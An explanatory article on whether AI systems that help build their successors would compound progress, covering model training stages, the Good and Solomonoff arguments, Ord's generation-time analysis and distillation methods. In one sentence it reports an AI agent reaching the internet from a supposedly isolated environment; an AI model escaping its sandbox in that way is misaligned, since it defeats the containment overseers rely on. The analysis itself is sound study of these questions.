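# AI systems that train their successors: whether progress would compound across generations, and what limits it

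## What it takes to build an AI model, and the claim about successors

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. People may still do part of the work. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it was speculative for most of the time since because no AI system could do much of the work. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next model. A successor here means a new AI model that an earlier one has wholly or partly built. Some researchers expect successors to arrive faster and faster once AI does most of the building, while others expect the process to run into limits early. Judging between these views requires knowing what building a model involves and which parts of it have been limited by how fast people can work.

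### From trial runs to release

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them little by little until the formula predicts well what comes next in a stretch of text. Few developers publish how they built their models. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi did so in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents how it made six models, the largest of which has about 379 billion weights.

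Building a model starts with research, mostly small trial runs. Pretraining, the main training stage, took most of the K2 Team's computing power, so the team could not repeat it to compare settings and made the important choices by testing small networks. One of these choices was the batch size, the amount of text the network processes before each adjustment of its weights. The team had planned on about 67 million tokens (words or fragments of words). It then trained networks of three widths at two batch sizes, with nine learning rates (the size of each adjustment) for each combination, or 54 runs in all. Halving the batch lowered the error on the training text by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. On text held back for checking, the gain was about one per cent at best, and at one width the result was slightly worse. The team halved the batch anyway. Someone had to think of the experiment, write the code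 for it and decide that the mixed result justified the change.

Developers next gather data such as web pages, books and academic papers, as *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes. The K2 Team added computer code, mathematics and text in many languages. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of this kind of material, but the K2 Team also produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, meaning text that AI models generated or rewrote.

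In pretraining, the network processes this text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is higher when the network gives less probability to the token that actually came next. After each batch, the software calculates, for every weight w, how the loss L would change if w rose slightly, then moves w a small distance in the direction that reduces L. In the simplest version, w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η is the learning rate. One such update of all the weights is called a gradient step. The largest K2 model was trained for 450,000 steps of about 33.5 million tokens each, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens.

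Developers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb counts six FLOP per token for every weight used to process it. The largest K2 model uses only about 24 billion weights for any one token, so by this rule its pretraining took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Engineers need to supervise such a run. Around step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Monitoring software repeatedly restarted the run from its last saved copy, but the loss kept spiking at nearly the same place until a rewind to step 196,000 got past it. About a thousand steps later, the software restarted the run from one saved copy more than forty times before rewinding further fixed the problem. The K2 Team deliberately leaves this decision to people. When a run repeatedly fails at one step, an engineer examines it and decides how far back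 to go.

After pretraining, the K2 Team continued with a smaller amount of more carefully chosen text and longer documents, a stage that many developers call midtraining. At this point the network can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do both. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains that this often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is more gradient steps on pairs of an instruction and a good response. People wrote the early collections of these responses, and also compared and rated the model's answers. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) describes how developers use this feedback to train a separate reward model, whose scores then guide the language model.

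Reinforcement learning needs no example answer. The model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and gradient steps make the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a reward model or from a program that checks the result, for instance by running the code that the model wrote. Researchers call a score from such a program a verifiable reward. The K2 Team trained five separate versions of its largest model this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and merged them into one.

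Pretraining took most of the K2 Team's computation, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of routes from human-level to superhuman AI, reports that elsewhere the later stages have started to use as much computation as pretraining, or more.

Developers evaluate the model throughout this process. When the K2 Team tested its merged model, it found several gaps, including poor performance with unfamiliar harnesses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps it going until it has finished a task. The team addressed the gaps with a last round of fine-tuning on demonstrations. Then came safety checks, work to make the model cheaper to run, and release. People have always decided whether the results were good enough for release.

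### The human bottleneck, and two ways round it

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, humans drove every step of AI development for most of the field's history. People wrote the text, the example answers and the code, gave the ratings and chose the experiments. This reliance on people limits progress through both the pace and the quality of their work, a limit called the human bottleneck in teaching. A specialist may need an afternoon to write one good solution to a hard problem, and raters cannot usefully rank two proofs if they can follow neither. Cheap AI labour would immediately relieve the shortage of hours, but it would not by itself supply a judgement that no person can make, unless something other than a person can check the answer.

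"AI trains AI" can mean two things here. An AI model may act as teacher, supplying the examples, answers or scores from which another model learns. Or it may act as researcher, designing and running the training: writing the code, choosing the trial runs, reading the results. *From AGI to ASI* draws much the same line, between improvement through the code and designs of the next system and improvement through data that one generation leaves to the next. It compares the first to genetic evolution and the second to culture. (It adds a third route, division of labour among many AI systems, and leaves open whether that will matter much.)

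AI can act as a teacher or as a researcher without doing both. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, acted only as a teacher. It reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games it played against itself, while the design its engineers had given it stayed fixed. Other AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a training run. If a developer used such a method to train a model on text written only by humans, AI would be acting only as a researcher. The two roles also have different limits, since a student can absorb only so much from a teacher and a researcher has to wait for experiments.

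Much of the literature does not clearly distinguish building a successor from other kinds of self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) criticizes the terms "self-refining", "self-rewarding" and "self-play" for covering activities that differ enormously in ambition. For example, a model that revises its answer before giving it does not change its weights or build a successor.

Anthropic divides the researcher's job further, into engineering, which covers writing code, setting up machines and overseeing training, and research, which covers deciding which experiments to run and how to interpret the results. Its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals.

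### The claim, step by step

The argument that progress will compound across successors comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good argued that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. He nevertheless opens the paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

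Good's version needs a machine that beats everyone at everything. The present-day version starts from partial help, and runs roughly as follows.

1. Building an AI model is intellectual work, and AI systems become able to do it.
2. They do it faster than people, or in greater quantity, so a successor arrives sooner or turns out better than people alone would have managed.
3. The successor is more capable than the model that built it, including at building AI models.
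4. It therefore produces the next successor in less time, or with a larger gain.
5. The same holds for every generation after that, so the gains compound and people no longer set the pace.

Steps 2 and 4 are easy to confuse. Anthony Aguirre, head of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that development gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than humans. That supports step 2, but it doesn't establish step 4. If AI workers cut the time between models from twelve months to four, and every later model also takes four, progress becomes three times as fast and then stays at that speed. Step 4 requires each generation to be better than the last at building models, by enough to outweigh any increase in the difficulty of the work.

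*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines "recursive gain" in a way that closely fits step 4. A system produces recursive gain when it helps make a successor that can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. The paper counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue across a sequence of systems. This requires much more than AI involvement. People have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a growing AI share of the work does not, on its own, demonstrate a sustained loop.

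Some disagreements about recursive self-improvement arise because people define it differently. According to ABC News, some companies use the term whenever AI contributes to better models, and others only when it does so without people. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines it broadly enough to include cases in which humans still do almost all of the work and cases in which the gains soon fade. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way, and the open question is whether steps 4 and 5 hold.

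### Three things that "training speed" can mean

The claim is about speed, and people who discuss the speed of training may have any of three quantities in mind.

The length of a training run is the time from its first gradient step to its last. For a given number of FLOP, this depends on how many chips the developer has and how well the software uses them. Post-training for the largest K2 model took 13.3 days, 4.7 of them for reinforcement learning and 8.6 for fine-tuning. The K2 Team's timeline leaves out the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran further trials and waited for machines.

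Those gaps count towards the generation time, which is the time from a model being available to its successor being available for the same work. Trial runs, evaluations and any halt that people impose count too. According to Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, OpenAI paused its frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen its safeguards after an AI agent reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment in September 2026. Such a pause adds to the generation time even if every run is as fast as before. A faster run may also save less time than one would hope. If a developer needs a year per generation and halves a 90-day training run, the generation time falls by 45 days, or about 12 per cent.

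The third quantity is the gain per generation, or how much better the successor is at building AI. A developer can trade it against the other two, for example by using a more efficient method to train a larger model in the same number of days. It is also the hardest to measure because there is no agreed scale of intelligence, so some of the mathematical models Ord discusses track the computational efficiency of AI systems instead.

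Many forecasts use a doubling time, which combines the generation time and the gain. If T is the generation time and capability rises from A₁ to A₂, the doubling time is T / log₂(A₂/A₁). A six-month generation that doubles capability and a twelve-month generation that quadruples it both have a doubling time of six months, but the first passes on its gains twice as often. Ord argues that, for this reason, generation time has a separate and neglected role. Generation time shrinks in physicist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 timetable, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

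Researchers have proposed a number of limits on the loop:

- AI researchers, however fast they think, would still have to wait for large trial runs to finish and share a finite supply of computing power for them.
- Training and testing a new model may take some minimum time that no improvement can remove, which would put a floor under the generation time.
- A network may absorb only so much usable information from each example, attempt or unit of computation, however good its teacher.
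- The stock of human-written text is finite, and text from AI models may not fully replace it.
- Each further improvement may take more research effort than the last, because the easier ideas go first.
- Improvement needs a reliable signal of what counts as better, and *From AGI to ASI* warns that such signals may not keep up with the systems that they are supposed to judge.
- If people have to review what AI produces, Anthropic points out, the speed of their reviewing becomes the limit.
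- Chip factories and power grids grow at a pace that better software can do only so much to change.

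## Why successive generations could arrive ever faster

Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research behind the doublings. After the first doubling, the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes only one year. The following doublings take six months, three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), so in theory computers become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year.

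The argument goes back to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which used different numbers. The halving series is a later simplification. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls it the argument for a speed explosion, and treats this as logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting cleverer, or cleverer without getting faster. Much the same mathematics applies to both, though, and the result depends on how quickly the intervals shrink.

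### Two early models

In Solomonoff's model the loop runs through hardware. He took the price of computing power to halve about every four years while human computer scientists did the work. Once machines amounted to a second community of the same size, he reasoned, the price would halve every two years. To see where this leads, let c be the size of the whole community, people and machines together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

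dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

where R is the rate of spending on AI and the constant a, about 0.173, gives the four-year doubling when c stays at 1. Cheaper computing enlarges the community, and a larger community makes computing cheaper sooner. Together the equations give dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2. Because of the c², the community grows to infinity by a definite date for any positive level of spending.

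If one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community (R = 1), Solomonoff calculated that infinity would arrive in 4.6 years. With a tenth of the money it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5, so a hundredfold budget cut adds only 17 years. He thought the middle case was realistic. He estimated that some forty years after he wrote, ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost 100 million dollars, and that spending ten million dollars a year from then on would be enough to reach infinity.

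He called the infinity "a bit high" and expected instead a community at least a hundred times larger within those 11 years. He noted that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid. He said his weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Until then, this had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he admitted he was relying on faith that others, not yet discovered, would follow.

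In a simple model, knowledge can go to infinity at a definite date even without the exponential. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started with an equally generous assumption, that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. He soon judged this too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker versions. If computers produce the knowledge and their speed equals the stock of knowledge, progress is exponential. If their speed equals the square of that stock, knowledge still goes to infinity at a definite date, which surprised him because a square grows much more slowly than an exponential. Speed would follow the square if, for instance, both the power of each computer and the number of computers grew in proportion to knowledge.

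Moravec (2003) returned to the gap between the two cases in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. Suppose x starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to x raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 2, x becomes infinite after 1 unit of time. With 1.1 it takes 10 units, and with 1.01 it takes 100. As the exponent falls towards 1, x takes longer to become infinite, but it still does so in finite time for any exponent above 1.

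### The usual equation, and growth that stops short of infinity

Recent work on recursive self-improvement mostly uses an equation of this form, and Ord takes it as his starting point:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the AI's capability, k is a constant, and r is the strength of the feedback. Economists would call r an elasticity, meaning that when capability rises by one per cent, the speed of progress rises by r per cent.

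The doubling times show why A reaches infinity in a finite time when r is above 1. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 1/2ʳ⁻¹ times as long as the one before. If r is 1, all doublings take equally long, so growth is exponential. If r is ½, each takes 41 per cent longer than the last, and progress falls behind an exponential. If r is 2, each takes half as long as the last, which gives the series 2, 1, ½ again. Even when r is 1.1 and each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take a finite time, about fifteen times the length of the first. Mathematicians call the date at which A becomes infinite a singularity, and futurists borrowed the word.

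In several recent models, A stands for the computational efficiency of AI, so a rise in A also increases the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run. This can push r above 1 even if ideas become harder to find.

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, although in this equation the two always occur together. If we replace kAʳ with any function f(A) that gives the speed of progress at each level of capability, gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of these small times, which is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. A singularity exists only if this integral is finite.

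If f(A) is A × log A, the speed of progress rises more than in proportion to A, so growth is faster than exponential. It is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, so doublings keep coming faster. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no upper limit, so capability is still finite on every date. Moravec had found the same growth with x(1 + log x), and had found that squaring the logarithm makes growth reach infinity in a finite time again.

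Ord thinks that progress at a rate of roughly A log A could occur in practice. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one benefits a little from the work of all the others, each might contribute in proportion to log A. He concedes that this requires narrow conditions, and that any duplication of effort could slow progress below this rate. As long as feedback is instantaneous, growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite in finite time remains an unusual case.

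He also doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will literally become infinite. The models are meant to describe a stretch of the trajectory, and they can still be accurate there even if they are wrong about the end. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares this with theories of gravity, whose infinities mark the limits of where the theory applies. His survey also describes a case where such a model failed. Several researchers fitted world population to the curve C/(T − t), which becomes infinite in the year T, and reported a good match with the historical record. The curve also had an economic explanation, since more people make more inventions and more inventions support more people. But population has not followed the curve since 1970. One later version of the model keeps the feedback but accounts for the limits of human reproduction,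 which removes the infinity.

### The same loop in discrete steps

AI development has a counterpart to those limits. In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, any rise in capability speeds up the research at once. But the model that does the research stays largely the same until its successor is ready, and then capability jumps. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone near a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. A smooth equation describes such short steps well enough, but the steps in AI development may last for months or years.

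Let Aₙ be the capability after n generations, with Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ). If f(A) = A² and capability starts at 1, the smooth equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each generation lasts one unit, capability at that moment is 2, and it then grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but capability stays finite for any choice of f, because each of a finite number of generations adds a finite amount. Smooth equations that include the delay also stay finite. Ord finds that if progress today depends on capability a fixed time ago, growth can still be faster than exponential but cannot reach infinity.

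The only way round this is for the generations themselves to get shorter. Write Tₙ for the nth generation time. Ord's theorem is that capability reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, both of these hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains in capability, generation by generation, add up to infinity.

He names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many stages in a finite time. The proof starts with what happens if either condition fails. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so their total gain is finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations. When both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish by a definite date and raise capability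 past every finite level.

Generation times must therefore shrink towards zero, and fast enough for their total to stay finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the first takes a year, the tenth about five weeks, and the thousandth less than nine hours. The total still grows without limit, because ⅓ and ¼ together exceed ½, the next four terms (1/5 to 1/8) also exceed ½, as do the next eight, and so on. It grows slowly, and a million generations take about 14.4 years. If the nth generation instead takes 1/2ⁿ years, the first lasts six months, the second three, and infinitely many fit inside a single year.

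Generation times that shrink only slightly faster than 1/n, such as 1/n¹·⁰¹, can add up to a finite total, and so do times of 1/n². Ord credits Moravec with seeing that chips therefore need not improve exponentially for the original argument about computers to work. The nth generation of machines could be n² times as fast as the first, though n times as fast would fall just short.

The condition on the gains is much easier to meet. They can even shrink from one generation to the next, as long as they don't shrink too quickly. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth generation takes time 1/n and multiplies A by 2ᴬ. In the second, the nth generation takes time 1/n¹·⁰¹ and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop reaches infinity in finite time, even though its gains are far smaller.

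That result is correct, but it classifies loops only by where they would end if they could run forever. A loop that never reaches infinity in finite time can still grow enormously within a few generations. If time is measured in years and the multiplying loop starts at 1, its capability after four generations, a little over two years, is a number with 620 digits. The loop with the tiny gains has by then added about 2, and after fifty years it has added about 69. It reaches infinity after roughly a hundred years, nearly all of them uneventful. Ord acknowledges that such classifications depend on an infinite range, and can only hope that they remain useful in a finite world.

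His result also explains why the doubling time is no substitute for the generation time. Suppose every generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. The doubling times are 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, halving just as in the series at the beginning. But each new rate lasts for a whole generation rather than a single doubling, so after four years there have been eight generations and capability is very large but finite. Shrinking doubling times indicate faster-than-exponential growth, but not whether generations are getting shorter.

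### What a floor does

An invented example shows how much depends on whether the generation time can keep falling. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the last, so that they take 12 months, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and so on. An endless series of these generations would take a total of 12/(1 − 0.8), or 60 months. If every generation doubled capability, capability would become infinite after five years.

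Now suppose that training and testing a model takes at least three months. The seventh generation is unaffected because it takes 3.1 months. The eighth, which begins after about 47 months, would have taken 2.5 months but now takes 3, as does every later generation.

| Generation | Capability at its end (start = 1) | Length without a floor | Finished, without a floor | Finished, with a 3-month floor |
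|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | month 12.0 | month 12.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.1 months | month 35.4 | month 35.4 |
| 7 | 128 | 3.1 months | month 47.4 | month 47.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 2.5 months | month 49.9 | month 50.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.6 months | month 53.6 | month 56.4 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 5 days | month 59.3 | month 86.4 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 14 hours | month 59.9 | month 116.4 |

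Once generation time reaches its floor of three months, there are four generations a year, each doubling capability, so capability grows 2⁴, or 16-fold, a year. That is eight times the twofold growth of the first year, but the growth rate has stopped rising, so growth is now only exponential.

The final growth rate depends more on the level of the floor than on how quickly generations shorten. If each generation were only 10 per cent shorter than the last, the floor would take effect at the fifteenth generation, after nearly eight years, and growth would still settle at 16-fold a year. A six-month floor would reduce that to fourfold. A one-month floor would raise it to 4,096-fold, so growth could be very fast even if it were only exponential.

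The example also assumes that each generation doubles capability, which is generous if research gets progressively harder. If each generation instead added a fixed amount, capability would grow linearly once generations took a constant three months. If the factor of improvement itself multiplied with each generation, capability would grow faster than exponentially even at that constant pace, though it would never become infinite.

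Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops may take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the code around itself, but he expects improvements of that kind to run out quickly if the underlying model doesn't change.

If so, an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. Then AI takes over more and more of the work, the generation time falls, and the growth rate climbs. Growth is faster than exponential only in this phase. When the generation time can fall no further, growth continues as a steady exponential at machine pace. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some ceiling, making the whole curve S-shaped. In the invented example, the growth rate climbs for 47 months before growth settles into the machine-paced exponential.

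This conjectured sequence assumes that each generation improves capability by a constant factor, and that the generation time reaches its floor well before capability reaches its ceiling. If capability reached its ceiling first, there might be little or no machine-paced exponential growth. The ceiling may also be lower than the limit of what intelligence can achieve. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm, that training data may lack the information that certain skills require, and that flaws in the AI that started the process may stall progress even earlier.

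He acknowledges that none of this makes the process safe. If AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring progress that would otherwise have taken a decade.

### What the curve measures

Plotting any of these curves requires a numerical measure of capability, and the choice of measure can change the curve's shape. There is no agreed definition of intelligence, and Ord argues that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems from least to most intelligent, nothing would determine how far apart their scores should be.

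Progress in computer chess looks linear or exponential depending on how it is measured. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses chess as evidence against an intelligence explosion. It notes that chess programs have improved in an almost straight line for more than thirty years on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength, although both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. Measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially. The post treats Elo as the natural measure of skill, which may be right, but without an argument for that choice, the chess record cannot show whether returns to better inputs are diminishing.

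Likewise, a quantity that grows faster than exponentially can have a logarithm that grows slower than exponentially. But if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date, so switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't change whether or when a singularity occurs.

On some measures, though, reaching infinity would mean little. Suppose that an AI system fails at one task in ten, then one in a thousand, then never. The average number of tasks between failures goes from 10 to 1,000 to infinity, but the success rate only rises from 90 to 99.9 to 100 per cent. Ord thinks the time horizon published by METR, an organization that tests AI models, is somewhat like this. The time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of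 computer work in the test, but the system might still be poor at learning from few examples, or at anything else that the test leaves out.

Computational efficiency has a similar weakness, because an explosion in efficiency mainly provides more AI labour. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and even unlimited computation might not help where no program can check the answers. But Ord regards models of efficiency as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, not just cheaper to run.

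### Why rising growth rates are weak evidence

Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any date. Ord uses the example of a good measure of capability, if one existed, growing by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would grow roughly as e to the power 0.05t², with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but always finite. Under dA/dt = kAʳ, however, faster-than-exponential growth requires r above 1, which makes capability infinite within a finite time. Ord's example shows how much that conclusion depends on the choice of equation.

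The same is true of the invented example, where the loops with and without the floor are identical for the first 47 months. An observer would see seven generations arrive, each sooner than the last, while growth rose from twofold to about 14-fold a year. The observer could not tell from this record whether capability would approach infinity at month 60 or settle into steady growth of 16-fold a year.

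The difficulty is more general than a hidden floor, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on the entire curve, including levels of capability no one has observed. Strong feedback later can also make up for weak feedback now. Ord therefore considers an r above 1 over some range to be limited evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 limited evidence against it, unless there is reason to expect the same relationship to continue.

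Noise makes it even harder to tell which side of the threshold r is on when r is close to 1. If k is 1 and capability starts at 1, then after five units of time capability is about 131 for r = 0.99, 148 for r = 1, and 169 for r = 1.01. Only the last becomes infinite, 95 units later. No existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to distinguish the three reliably, even after capability has grown more than a hundredfold. Moravec noticed something similar in his much more explosive model, where a stretch of the curve on its way to infinity "might be mistaken for exponential".

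More data on capability alone would not remove the problem, so Ord suggests also looking at whether r has been rising or falling, and how quickly and how far the generation time can shrink. He proposes governments might require the leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

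## How one model teaches another

The curves in the previous section assume that each generation is better than the last. An AI model acting as a researcher can improve its successor by finding a better design. It is less obvious how a model can do this as a teacher, because a student that copied its teacher perfectly would only equal it. Whether a student can surpass its teacher depends largely on whether answers are checked against anything besides the teacher's judgment.

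### Copying the teacher's probabilities

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which is usually larger. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the classic version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Ordinary training text shows a network only which word came next. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the loss on the last word is the same whether the network put its remaining probability on Sydney or on Paris. A teacher might assign 90 per cent to Canberra, 9 to Sydney and 1 to Paris, so the student can also learn that Sydney is the more plausible mistake.

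Small probabilities have little effect on the loss, so Hinton and his colleagues flattened the distribution first. A network computes a score zᵢ for each possible output i and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. At a temperature of 2, the 90, 9 and 1 per cent become about 70, 22 and 7. If pᵢ stands for the teacher's flattened probabilities and qᵢ for the student's at the same temperature, the student's loss is

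L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − λ log c

where c is the probability that the student gives to the correct answer at temperature 1, and λ is a small weight. The first term is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Its gradients shrink in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² makes up for that. The second term is the only part of the loss that doesn't come from the teacher. A small student usually cannot match its teacher exactly, and Hinton and his colleagues found that it helps if the student errs towards the correct answer.

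This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot see in full. It also passes on the teacher's mistakes wherever no correct answer is available for the second term. A student language model that trains only on text from others also never has to recover from its own mistakes during training. In use, it writes one token at a time, and one odd choice can lead it into text unlike its training data.

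### Correcting the student's own text

On-policy distillation avoids that problem by having the student write the text. The teacher computes next-token probabilities at every position of what the student wrote, and gradient steps move the student's probabilities towards them. According to *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the default loss at each position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

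Σᵥ qᵥ log(qᵥ/pᵥ)

where v runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary, q is the student's probability and p the teacher's. The sum is zero when the two agree, and large when the student favours a token that the teacher rates as unlikely. The forward version swaps p and q. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains what difference this makes. The forward version penalizes a student for missing anything the teacher considers likely, so a small student may spread its probability too thinly. The reverse version penalizes it for writing what the teacher considers unlikely, so the student tends to settle on one of the teacher's ways of answering and ignore the rest.

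A small amount of text can teach a model a lot, because each token provides its own correction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used on-policy distillation to pass on a preference for a particular animal. A few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, had about 90 per cent of the effect of 20,000. But this was a very simple trait in a small model, and a difficult skill may well need far more text.

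The method works less well when the teacher has to assess text that it would never have produced. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes how the teacher's guidance gets worse further into the student's answer. Developers also often save computation by calculating the loss for only a few tokens at each position. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), these are the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. If the teacher's most likely token is not among them, the loss has no term for it, so the student is unlikely to learn an approach that it never comes close to trying.

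Some developers use several teachers, each a specialist in one subject, and send each question to the teacher for that subject. The student could then become better overall than any single teacher, although in each subject it is still trained only to match the specialist.

### Training on answers that pass a check

A simpler method skips the probabilities and trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek taught a set of small models this way in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An intermediate version of its reasoning model, R1, wrote several solutions to each of many problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek kept only the correct solutions that were readable and didn't mix languages. This left about 600,000 solutions, and the company added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. It then fine-tuned open models from Alibaba and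 Meta, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, on all of this data.

To test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, DeepSeek also trained one with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
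|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32-billion-weight student, taught by R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32-billion-weight model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The student with a teacher did much better than the model without one, but it stayed below R1 on all four tests. The size of this advantage varies. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) puts the average lead at 13 points for DeepSeek, but the French company Mistral found a lead of less than two points in a similar comparison (60.7 against 58.9).

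The teacher does seem to contribute something new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models with seven billion weights and found that one of DeepSeek's students solved more problems than the model it was built from, no matter how many attempts each had. By contrast, models trained with reinforcement learning seemed to solve only problems that the original model could already solve with enough attempts. The comparison used small models and dates from early 2025, so its findings may not hold for much longer training runs.

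So far, distillation has been a way to spread abilities from large models to small ones. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### How a student can overtake its teacher

The filter can also make the student better than its teacher. Suppose a teacher solves each of 1,000 problems in 20 per cent of its attempts. If it makes 16 independent attempts at each problem, the probability that all 16 fail is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3 per cent, so it solves about 970 of the problems at least once. About 3,200 of its 16,000 solutions are correct. If a checker discards the rest, the student trains only on correct solutions. A student that learned to write such solutions reliably would solve at the first attempt problems that its teacher solves one time in five. It could then become the next teacher and start on harder problems.

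The method stops being practical when the teacher almost never succeeds. If the teacher solves a problem in one attempt in a hundred, 16 attempts have only a 15 per cent chance of including a correct solution. At one in a thousand, the chance is below 2 per cent, and raising it to 97 per cent would take more than 3,500 attempts. If the teacher cannot solve the problem at all, there are no correct solutions for the checker to keep.

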